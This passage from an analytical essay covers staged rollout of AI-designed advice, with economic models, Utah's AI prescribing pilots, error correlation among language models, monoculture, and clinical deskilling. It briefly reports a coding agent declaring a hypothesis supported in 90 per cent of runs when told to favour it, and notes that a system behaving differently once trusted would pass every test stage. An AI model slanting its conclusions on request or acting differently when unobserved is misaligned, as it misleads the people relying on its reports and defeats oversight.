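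Suppose a ministry allows an AI-designed curriculum in up to 5 per cent of schools for two years, and plans to raise the cap to 20 per cent if exam results are good. If the developer privately finds a fault in the first year and stops at 2 per cent, pupils benefit from its caution. But if the developer privately finds that the curriculum is excellent, the other schools must still wait until the ministry has enough evidence to agree. The cap guarantees that a bad curriculum reaches at most 5 per cent of schools in those two years, but pupils elsewhere may miss out if the curriculum is good.

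### What the speed limit assumes

The model's most important assumption is that there is only one firm, so when that firm finds a fault and slows down, adoption of the technology slows too. If there were several firms, a rival that hadn't found the fault could take over the first firm's customers, and society would lose the benefit of the first firm's caution. The regulator could still cap total adoption, but would have to divide the cap among the firms.

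The regulator also has to be able to measure the level and enforce the cap. A ministry can count the schools that use a curriculum, but it can't easily count the parents who ask a chatbot how to teach their children to read. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

The model also doesn't allow anyone to go back. That suits an invention that nobody can forget, but schools can often return to their old curriculum. If they can do so easily, a sensible cap would be higher. On the other hand, going slowly can give people time to make a harmful technology safer, a benefit that the basic model omits. The theorems still hold in a version that includes it.

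### When it pays to go slowly

Economists who studied only one of the two ways of learning have reached different conclusions about speed. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns only by waiting. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it could not then switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

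Their example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The table shows the solutions to their formula for two rates of improvement.

| | New technology grows 0.6 points a year faster than the old | New technology grows 1.8 points a year faster |
|---|---|---|
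| First sectors should switch after | 18 years | 9 years |
| Half should have switched after | 35 years | 48 years |
| Last sectors should switch after | 43 years | 59 years |

The better technology starts earlier but takes longer to spread everywhere, because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful. The long-run gains are also so large that starting a little later barely reduces them.

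These numbers depend heavily on how quickly a disaster would become apparent. If it took five years on average instead of 20, the last sectors should switch after about 21 years in the slower case and 25 in the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values for AI, so the table isn't a schedule for adopting it.

The model also assumes that society would learn just as much if no sector switched, so some sectors switch early because they have less to lose, not as a trial. For AI advice, this assumption seems right for dangers that researchers can discover in a laboratory, but wrong for the effects of a curriculum on children.

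*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares this kind of learning with learning by doing. In the model, people choose how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of people who adopt, while under what Gans calls lab learning, the chance is fixed regardless of adoption.

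The table works out an example in which a practice brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does 4 units of harm. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first, and lab learning has an even chance of discovering the harm. The last three columns show what share of people should adopt in the first period. (Some formulas in the 2024 draft contain misprints, so the figures come from solving the model directly.)

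| Chance that the practice is harmful | Can adopters go back? | No learning | Learning by doing | Lab learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 per cent | No | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28 per cent | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 28 per cent | No | 0% | 42% | 0% |

If the practice has a 28 per cent chance of being harmful, it does more harm than good on average, so nobody should adopt it if they can't learn from using it. But if use reveals the harm and adopters can go back, everyone should try it for one period. They expect to lose a little at first, but have a 72 per cent chance of finding that they can safely keep the benefit. If adopters can't go back, fewer than half should try it.

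When harms appear quickly and people can easily reverse adoption, staging may only delay the discovery of those harms. It is much more useful when adopters cannot reverse their choice.

The model assumes that a harm can become apparent while people are first adopting the practice. If the harm takes longer to appear, everyone could adopt the practice, see no problem and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

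Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a test before full release, unless the regulator already expects the harm to be small. A single developer releases its system to a limited number of users, and the regulator then approves or withdraws it. This works better than making the developer pay for any damage, because developers tend to be optimistic and would expect to pay little. The regulator can't correct for their optimism without knowing how strong it is, and developers could save money by pretending to be worried.

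The best size for the test depends on what people expect to gain from it. Suppose a country has a million people and a test on 100,000 would be certain to give useful information. For a smaller test, the chance is the square root of the fraction of 100,000 people it includes. If the expected later gain per person is a tenth of the expected harm from exposing one person to the test, the best test has 25,000 people and a 50% chance of giving useful information. A developer who put the gain at a fifth of the harm would want to test on all 100,000.

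Guerreiro and colleagues find that when release is irreversible, the regulator should either allow or forbid it, without a test. But they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which removes any reason to learn. In the example based on Gans's model, an irreversible first step can still be worthwhile, because the information it produces protects everyone who hasn't yet adopted.

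### Twelve districts in four steps

The models do not specify how to choose the places that go first or how to judge their results. Medical researchers address both problems with the stepped-wedge trial. All sites start with the old practice and switch to the new one in random order, a few at a time. The sites still waiting to switch serve as a comparison group.

The Gambia used this design when it introduced a hepatitis B vaccine for infants in 1986. It couldn't start everywhere at once, so vaccination teams began giving the vaccine in random order over about four years. The vaccine is meant to prevent liver cancer, which usually takes decades to develop. Some children received it and others born in the same year didn't, depending on where they lived, so researchers could keep comparing the two groups long after the rollout had finished.

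A ministry that wants to try an AI-designed reading programme in 12 districts could randomly divide them into four groups of three and switch one group to the programme each year, starting in the second year.

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| B | Old | Old | AI | AI | AI |
| C | Old | Old | Old | AI | AI |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | AI |

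The lottery prevents officials from putting their richest districts first, as China's ministries tended to do. The waiting districts also show what would have happened without the programme. Suppose 60 per cent of pupils pass a reading test in year 1, and the pass rate would rise by one point a year everywhere without the programme. In year 2, the rate reaches 65 per cent in Group A and 61 per cent in the other nine districts. If the ministry looked only at Group A, it would credit the programme with five points, but the true effect is four.

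Real results would be much messier, and three districts provide little evidence. By year 3 the ministry can compare six districts on the new programme with six on the old one, which is the most balanced comparison it will get. By year 5 no districts remain on the old programme.

Suppose the programme has a hidden fault, and each district using it has an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing the fault each year. The next table compares the staged rollout with one in which all 12 districts switch in year 2.

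| By the end of | Districts using the programme if staged | Chance that the fault has appeared if staged | Chance if all 12 switch in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 3 | 27% | 72% |
| Year 3 | 6 | 61% | 92% |
| Year 4 | 9 | 85% | 98% |

As Gans's model would suggest, the ministry finds the fault sooner if it switches every district at once, but by then all 12 have adopted the faulty programme. If the ministry stages the rollout and stops when the fault appears, an average of 6.8 districts will have adopted it.

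How much staging helps depends on whether districts can return to the old programme. If they can do so at the end of the year in which the fault appears, staging cuts the average amount of faulty teaching over the four years from 16.6 district-years to 12.7. If they can't, staging keeps about five districts from ever adopting the faulty programme. If the new programme is sound, the districts in groups B, C and D lose 18 district-years of better teaching out of a possible 48.

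The schedule is poor at detecting slow harms. By the end of year 4, Group A has used the programme for three years, and the ministry will get no longer comparison with a group still on the old programme. If the programme makes children lose interest in books five years later, every district will have adopted it by then. The ministry could lengthen each step or keep Group D on the old programme until Group A's pupils are older, but if the programme is good, either choice would make districts wait longer for its benefits.

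Stepped-wedge trials also usually promise every site the new practice eventually, which makes them easier to accept because no site stays in the comparison group for good. But if the ministry keeps that promise whatever the results, even bad results won't stop the rollout. It would need to announce a stopping rule before the rollout starts, such as a pause if pass rates in the AI districts fall two points below those in the other districts.

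### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has the clearest example of staged approval for AI decisions. Its Office of AI Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

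Besides patient numbers, the state adds a test of performance, which the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes for its clinical pilots in general. An AI tool normally has to agree with the doctors checking its work at a set rate before it moves to lighter supervision, so too much disagreement should stop the next stage. The company can propose the rate, but the office and the licensing agency have to approve it.

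Comparing the AI's recommendations with doctors' is a reasonable safeguard against obvious mistakes. But it can't reveal mistakes that doctors make too, and it counts against the AI when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong. The condition of patients' skin would be a better measure of success. The stages don't include a randomly chosen group of similar patients who see a doctor as usual, so it will be hard to tell whether the AI's patients do better or worse.

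The patient numbers are also small for finding rare harms. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if none of the first 500 does. This may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, which are fairly safe, but the same numbers would be much less reassuring for heart drugs.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits Nolla to 12 months, and state law allows at most two one-year extensions. Three years is long enough to see whether someone's acne clears up, but too short to see how people fare if they get used to having no regular doctor.

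An earlier pilot shows why the details of a test matter. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Under the original terms, doctors could stop checking every renewal after the first 250 in total. The lists of approved drugs in Utah's renewal pilots include about 200 medicines, so an AI could have reached 250 by renewing common blood pressure pills and hardly any of the others. The state later changed the rule to 250 for each group of medicines and removed two drugs from the list. Once the AI passes that threshold, doctors review a random sample of about 10 per cent of renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

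In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot because it was worried that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied by defending the safeguards and promising to involve the board more in judging pilots. According to Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

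The dispute shows that people outside the pilot can challenge it while it is running. Utah helps them by publishing the agreements, which specify what each company must report each month. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, so it can stop a pilot over a harm that nobody thought to include in the benchmarks, if someone notices it.

### Sandboxes for medical devices and finance

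Regulators use "sandbox" for several things, some of which involve no staged rollout. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched its AI Airlock in 2024 to work out how to regulate medical devices that use AI. The first round covered a handful of products, including one that drafts the summary of a radiology report. Companies and officials examined problems such as how to detect invented findings and how to notice when a product's performance declines after hospitals start using it.

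The Airlock mainly produces knowledge for regulators and manufacturers. A product that does well doesn't automatically move on to more hospitals, because it still needs the usual approval. So a bad result wouldn't by itself block a next stage, although it might lead the manufacturer to change the product or the MHRA to ask harder questions later. The work is useful, but it is closer to laboratory learning than to a trial of AI advice in a community.

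Finance has more experience testing products on real customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced its sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. In a sandbox, a firm tries a new product on a limited number of customers for a few months, with safeguards agreed with the regulator. The authority has since added AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms ready to use AI systems in real markets.

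A bad result here can stop the next stage. The regulator can end a test or refuse to authorise a wider launch, and the firm can drop a product that customers don't want. In 2017 the regulator reported that about 90 per cent of the firms that had completed testing in the first group were going on to a wider launch. It may have chosen good firms, or the tests may have been easy to pass. Outsiders could judge this better if the regulator published a list of the results that would have made a firm fail.

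The main weakness of all these schemes is that a system that behaves differently once people trust it would pass every stage.

Small tests also miss harms that depend on scale. A test with a few hundred customers can show whether an AI adviser explains a pension clearly, but not what happens when millions of savers receive the same advice and sell the same shares on the same day. Only wide use can reveal that, so a regulator would need to keep monitoring the adviser after the last stage and be able to reduce the number of people using it.

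## Diversity among the models that give advice

Savers are less likely to sell the same shares on the same day if they take advice from different models. A ministry could also show a plan to several models before testing it anywhere, in case one catches a mistake the others miss. Both benefits depend on the models failing in different cases, which a wide choice of models doesn't guarantee.

"Diversity" can mean many suppliers, many separately built models, or models that make mistakes on different cases. Having many suppliers protects buyers if one raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but several suppliers may be selling the same model under different names. Separately built models may have learned from much the same text and so make the same mistakes. Only the third kind of diversity filters out mistakes.

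Error correlation is the degree to which different models are wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if the models make mistakes independently of each other, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models.

### The effective number of advisers

Suppose n models are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation ρ. If someone averages their estimates, independent errors partly cancel out, but shared errors don't. If each model's error has variance σ², the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the n models are worth:

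m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten models with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent advisers. As the number of models n grows, the equivalent number of independent advisers m approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation, so no number of models with this correlation is equivalent to more than 2.

| Error correlation | Three models are worth | Ten models are worth | Upper limit |
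|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Correlated errors also make agreement among models weaker evidence that their answer is right. Suppose each of three models answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that on half the questions they all repeat an answer from the same source, and on the other half they answer independently. Their error correlation is then 0.5, and a unanimous answer is right 86 per cent of the time.

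With ten such models, the figure falls to 82 per cent, barely better than asking one. Ten independent models would seldom all agree, so when these ten do, it is usually because they share a source.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even if nobody compares the models' answers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rely on its own human evaluator or on a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

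Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 if it comes from a human evaluator and by 2.2 if it comes from the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table shows the average value of the person each firm hires.

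| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its own evaluator | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.9 | 61.9 |

Each of the two firms does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, both end up slightly worse off than when neither did. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas two separate evaluators would give the candidate two chances. The firms' combined result is best when only one of them uses the algorithm.

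The loss here is only 0.2 per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time instead of 60. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4 per cent. They also show that with some other patterns of error, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a more general version of the model, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by pursuing their own interests.

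Hiring also differs from most decisions made with AI advice, because only one firm can hire a given person, while several towns can use the same reading programme. The result applies most directly where those taking the advice compete, for example when twenty towns all try to attract the same industry.

Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. The firms did well with independent evaluations, but slightly better when they all used one ranking that averaged those evaluations. So a single system can do as well as several if it combines their evaluations.

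The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system may explore too little. It keeps choosing candidates it already rates highly, and nobody learns whether it was wrong about the rest. AI advice that everyone follows has the same drawback.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

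Several researchers used the formula to calculate how many independent advisers a panel of models was worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and judged their answers against those of 100 people per question. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses to a prompt. They tested five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, and then GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product labels for online shopping. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

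| | Advisers | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kind of language questions as Kohli and found that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes.

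Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions in one dataset, and they were right on 90.9 per cent of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed. Very little of the difference arose because some questions were harder for all the models.

The forecasting figure needs more caution because part of the correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. Any two forecasters who give an event a 50 per cent chance will be off by the same amount whatever happens. Spiro also found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

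Some pairs of models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Buyers therefore need to measure the correlation between the particular models they are considering.

Average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 per cent. If every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. However, 17 problems is a small number, and the strongest models have become much better at mathematics since then.

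Shared training material probably explains some of the overlap. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares four models' answers to the same questions about 300 writing systems. The models differed in accuracy, but they wrongly credited scripts with the same features and overlooked the same real ones.

These measurements require an answer key. Nobody has one for how to bring up children or organise a pension system, so nobody knows how correlated the models' errors are on these questions. Models may well share more errors on them, because developers can't correct mistakes that no test reveals.

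### Scientists who consult an AI

The effect of shared advice on a whole community is harder to measure, so O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) simulated a community of 100 scientists in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*. Each scientist has 20 yes-or-no choices to make about methods and beliefs. How well one choice works depends on five others, so a scientist who makes only small changes can get stuck on a poor combination when better ones exist. In each round, a scientist copies a more successful colleague, changes one choice at random or asks an AI system.

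The AI system can suggest changes to four of the 20 choices at once. A uniform system suggests what one of the community's most successful members chose for those four. A personalised system tries all 16 combinations and recommends the one that works best with the scientist's other choices. Scientists accept a suggestion only if it helps them.

When the uniform system replaced some of the copying between colleagues, it helped at first, but the scientists soon became alike and settled on a mediocre solution. When the system replaced some of their own experiments, their community did worse than all the others.

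Personalised advice gave the best results when scientists consulted the system a quarter of the time. When they consulted it three-quarters of the time, they also got stuck, and communities did best when only half their members had the system. The members without it kept experimenting, and their discoveries spread to the others.

The harm from frequent queries depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that the AI system can work on only the same four choices, so it soon has nothing left to improve. The second is that each query uses up a round in which the scientist could have experimented, whereas a real scientist can query a chatbot and run an experiment on the same day. Frequent personalised advice helped on an even more rugged landscape. The case against uniform advice is stronger than the case against frequent queries, because it depends on everyone receiving pieces of the same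 few solutions.

### Forty analyses by coding agents

Real AI systems may not give such uniform advice. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent ran the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs.

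The agents used several methods. Codex produced 359 estimates, about as many as a sample of 20 human teams, and Claude Code produced 1,058. None of their statistical models exactly matched any in the human sample. Their estimates were still mostly close to the human ones, and most showed no clear effect.

This is good evidence that one AI system can approach a problem in more than one way, but weaker evidence that the systems think independently. The two agents' methods resembled each other more than they resembled the human teams' methods. Everyone also had the same question and data, whereas O'Brien's scientists had to find a good direction for themselves. Two agents might analyse a reading programme in twenty different ways without either asking whether children enjoy reading.

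The agents' conclusions were less stable than their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the task but told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent. Codex's share rose only from 15 to 25 per cent. A ministry that wants honest advice should therefore word its question neutrally and decide beforehand what result would count as support.

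### Finding advisers that err differently

Zhong and colleagues call for more varied models but don't say how to get them. One way is to train them on different material. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a review by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who found that current models lean towards Western, educated and liberal views. They want developers to use more material from other languages and traditions, and to have reviewers judge answers by several standards. This could make each model better informed, but if every developer added the same material, the models might still share their remaining mistakes.

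Specialist models can differ more, because they can use information that the others lack. A model trained on one region's soil and harvest records may include information about a local pest that was absent from general models' training data. Hedden and Raghavan point out that gathering separate information is expensive and may add little, but it can greatly benefit someone whose rivals all rely on the same narrow source.

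A ministry can also tell one model to argue against a plan. Claude Code's response to the biased instruction suggests that a model told to object will often object to good plans too, so its objection is weak evidence that the plan is bad. Its reasons may still be useful if someone can check them. For example, it might claim that a similar plan failed in Denmark.

All these methods can mean consulting a weaker model, which can make the combined advice less accurate. Suppose the best adviser is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and a ministry adds two others whose errors are independent. If each of these is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 93 per cent of the time. If each is right only 70 per cent of the time, the vote is right 87 per cent of the time, and the ministry would do better to follow the best adviser alone. The two added advisers must each be right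 more than 75 per cent of the time for the vote to beat the best adviser, and this threshold would be higher if the errors were correlated.

Hossain and colleagues found that a more diverse panel of models can be either less or more accurate. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of advisers from 1.9 to 3.8. On a general test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. On a test about the safety of responses, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, by 71 per cent to 68.

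Weaker models can be useful without having an equal vote. Suppose a model that is right 70 per cent of the time checks the one that is right 90 per cent of the time, again with independent errors. They agree on two-thirds of questions, and their shared answer is right 95 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the stronger model is right only 79 per cent of the time, so those questions are worth examining further, although this takes time and will usually confirm the stronger model's answer.

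Public buyers could require some of this diversity in their contracts. Hedden and Raghavan quote a proposal to make it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Such a rule would increase the number of suppliers, but two suppliers' models may still make the same mistakes. A better rule would require bidders' models to answer the same questions about past cases with known results, preferably cases too recent for the models to have learned the answers. The buyer could then choose a second model that does well where the first one fails.

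Li and colleagues' results suggest that making a panel of models more diverse need not make it less accurate. They started with a panel of the most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two redundant members with models that ranked 15th or lower for accuracy. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and its errors became much more varied.

Such a comparison should also record which wrong answers the models give. If two models give different wrong answers, the user can tell from the disagreement that at least one is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that counts only cases where two models choose the same wrong answer, and samples each model five times because its answers can vary.

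### One panel for everyone, or a different model in each place

A country could have three models vote and follow the winning recommendation everywhere, or let each model advise a third of its towns. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of recommending a harmful practice instead of a sound one. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5, where the correlation comes from the same kind of shared source as before.

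| | Average share of towns harmed | Chance that every town is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| One model advises everyone | 10% | 10% |
| Three models vote, independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Each model advises a third of the towns, independent errors | 10% | 0.1% |
| Three models vote, error correlation 0.5 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Each model advises a third of the towns, error correlation 0.5 | 10% | 5% |

Having the models vote prevents more harm on average, but when the vote is wrong, every town is harmed at once and none is left for comparison. Dividing the towns among the models keeps most failures local and shows which advice works, though more towns get bad advice in the meantime. Towns could later copy whichever advice did best, but the table doesn't account for this. Correlated errors make both plans less effective, and when the towns are divided among the models, they raise the chance that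 every town is harmed fiftyfold.

### When advisers disagree

Several advisers can lead to a worse decision than one, because weaker models may outvote the best one. This happened on two of Kohli's three datasets. On one of them, the panel was right 77.7 per cent of the time and its best member 84.2 per cent. *SynthAVE*'s panel, however, did better than each of its members.

People may also treat correlated votes as separate pieces of evidence. In up to 28 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every vote separately made one AI system look significantly better than another, but a test that allowed for shared errors showed no significant difference.

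A compromise can be worse than either original plan. The scientists in O'Brien's simulation often found late that a piece of someone else's successful solution didn't work with the rest of their own. A school that combines half of one AI-designed curriculum with half of another could have the same trouble. An official who consults five models can also follow whichever one recommends what he or she already wanted, then describe the decision as expert advice.

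Someone therefore has to settle disagreements, and asking another AI system to do it has drawbacks. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. When Chen had a small model choose which of 15 models should answer each question, it picked the same one every time.

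Hossain and colleagues recommend testing voting rules on a small set of cases with trusted answers before choosing one for new cases. On eight outside datasets, this procedure led to a simple majority every time, so a complicated rule may not be worth the trouble. When there are no trusted answers for an AI recommendation, an official accountable for the results should decide, under a rule published in advance. If the models disagree because one gives more weight to individual freedom and another to tradition, the question is political, and residents or their representatives should settle it.

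When the models disagree about facts, they give towns different plans to test, and two towns can each try one. But a rule for settling disputes doesn't help when all the models recommend the same harmful practice, and that mistake would show up only in the results.

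## Keeping practices that do not depend on AI

There are three reasons to keep an older practice going after most people have adopted an AI recommendation. A mistake that every model makes will show up in the results only if some people are not following the advice. People also need something to return to if the recommendation fails. And those who work without AI may come up with improvements that its users would miss.

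Each reason for keeping these practices means preserving something different. A comparison requires some cases handled without AI, such as patients whose doctors diagnose them unaided, who otherwise resemble the cases handled with it. A fallback requires people who could take over the work at short notice and do it well. They can use AI most of the time if they practise enough without it. New methods come from people who do the work regularly and are free to change how they do it. These needs can conflict. A clinic that changed its manual technique every month might discover a lot, but researchers would be comparing AI with a different technique each month.

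An archive is much cheaper, but it meets none of these needs fully. Old records show how patients did, but other things were different then too. Old methods may inspire new ones, but somebody still has to try them out. Written instructions help with a fallback, but they tend to leave out whatever the writer took for granted. Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, shows how easily people miss a step. In 1861 Aboriginal people gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers later made their own by grinding the seeds and adding water, as they had seen the cooks do, but they didn't roast the seed cases first. The cakes filled them up but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

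### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

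Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it. But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or had different kinds of patients. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination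 hardly changed.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients examined with AI, also below the original 28.4 per cent. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had lowered detection for everyone.

If the loss of skill is real, the system's apparent effect depends on the baseline. It seems to raise detection by 3 points compared with the same doctors' days without AI, but to lower it by 3 points compared with their work before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in their comparison groups also used AI at other times.

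### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
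|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that group did about as well after losing AI as before they had it. The experienced doctors' results barely changed, although the uncertainty doesn't rule out a fall of about 5 points. The two studies therefore don't flatly contradict each other.

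The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors who had to fall back on working without it would soon recover, but this wouldn't help a comparison group whose doctors keep alternating. The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

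*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of AI in diagnosis and classed the Polish result as a signal from a single study that other causes could explain. Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating. In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting blind spots. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital allows the loss of skills it would need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

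### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Henrich blames the loss of Tasmania's harder crafts on a shortage of learners, while his critics think people gave up tools they no longer needed. The critics' explanation may be more worrying for AI adoption. A country of fifty million has plenty of potential learners, but few of them will take up a craft that a machine does well enough. Keeping a skill therefore depends on how many people still practise and teach it, and there may be very few of them even in a large country.

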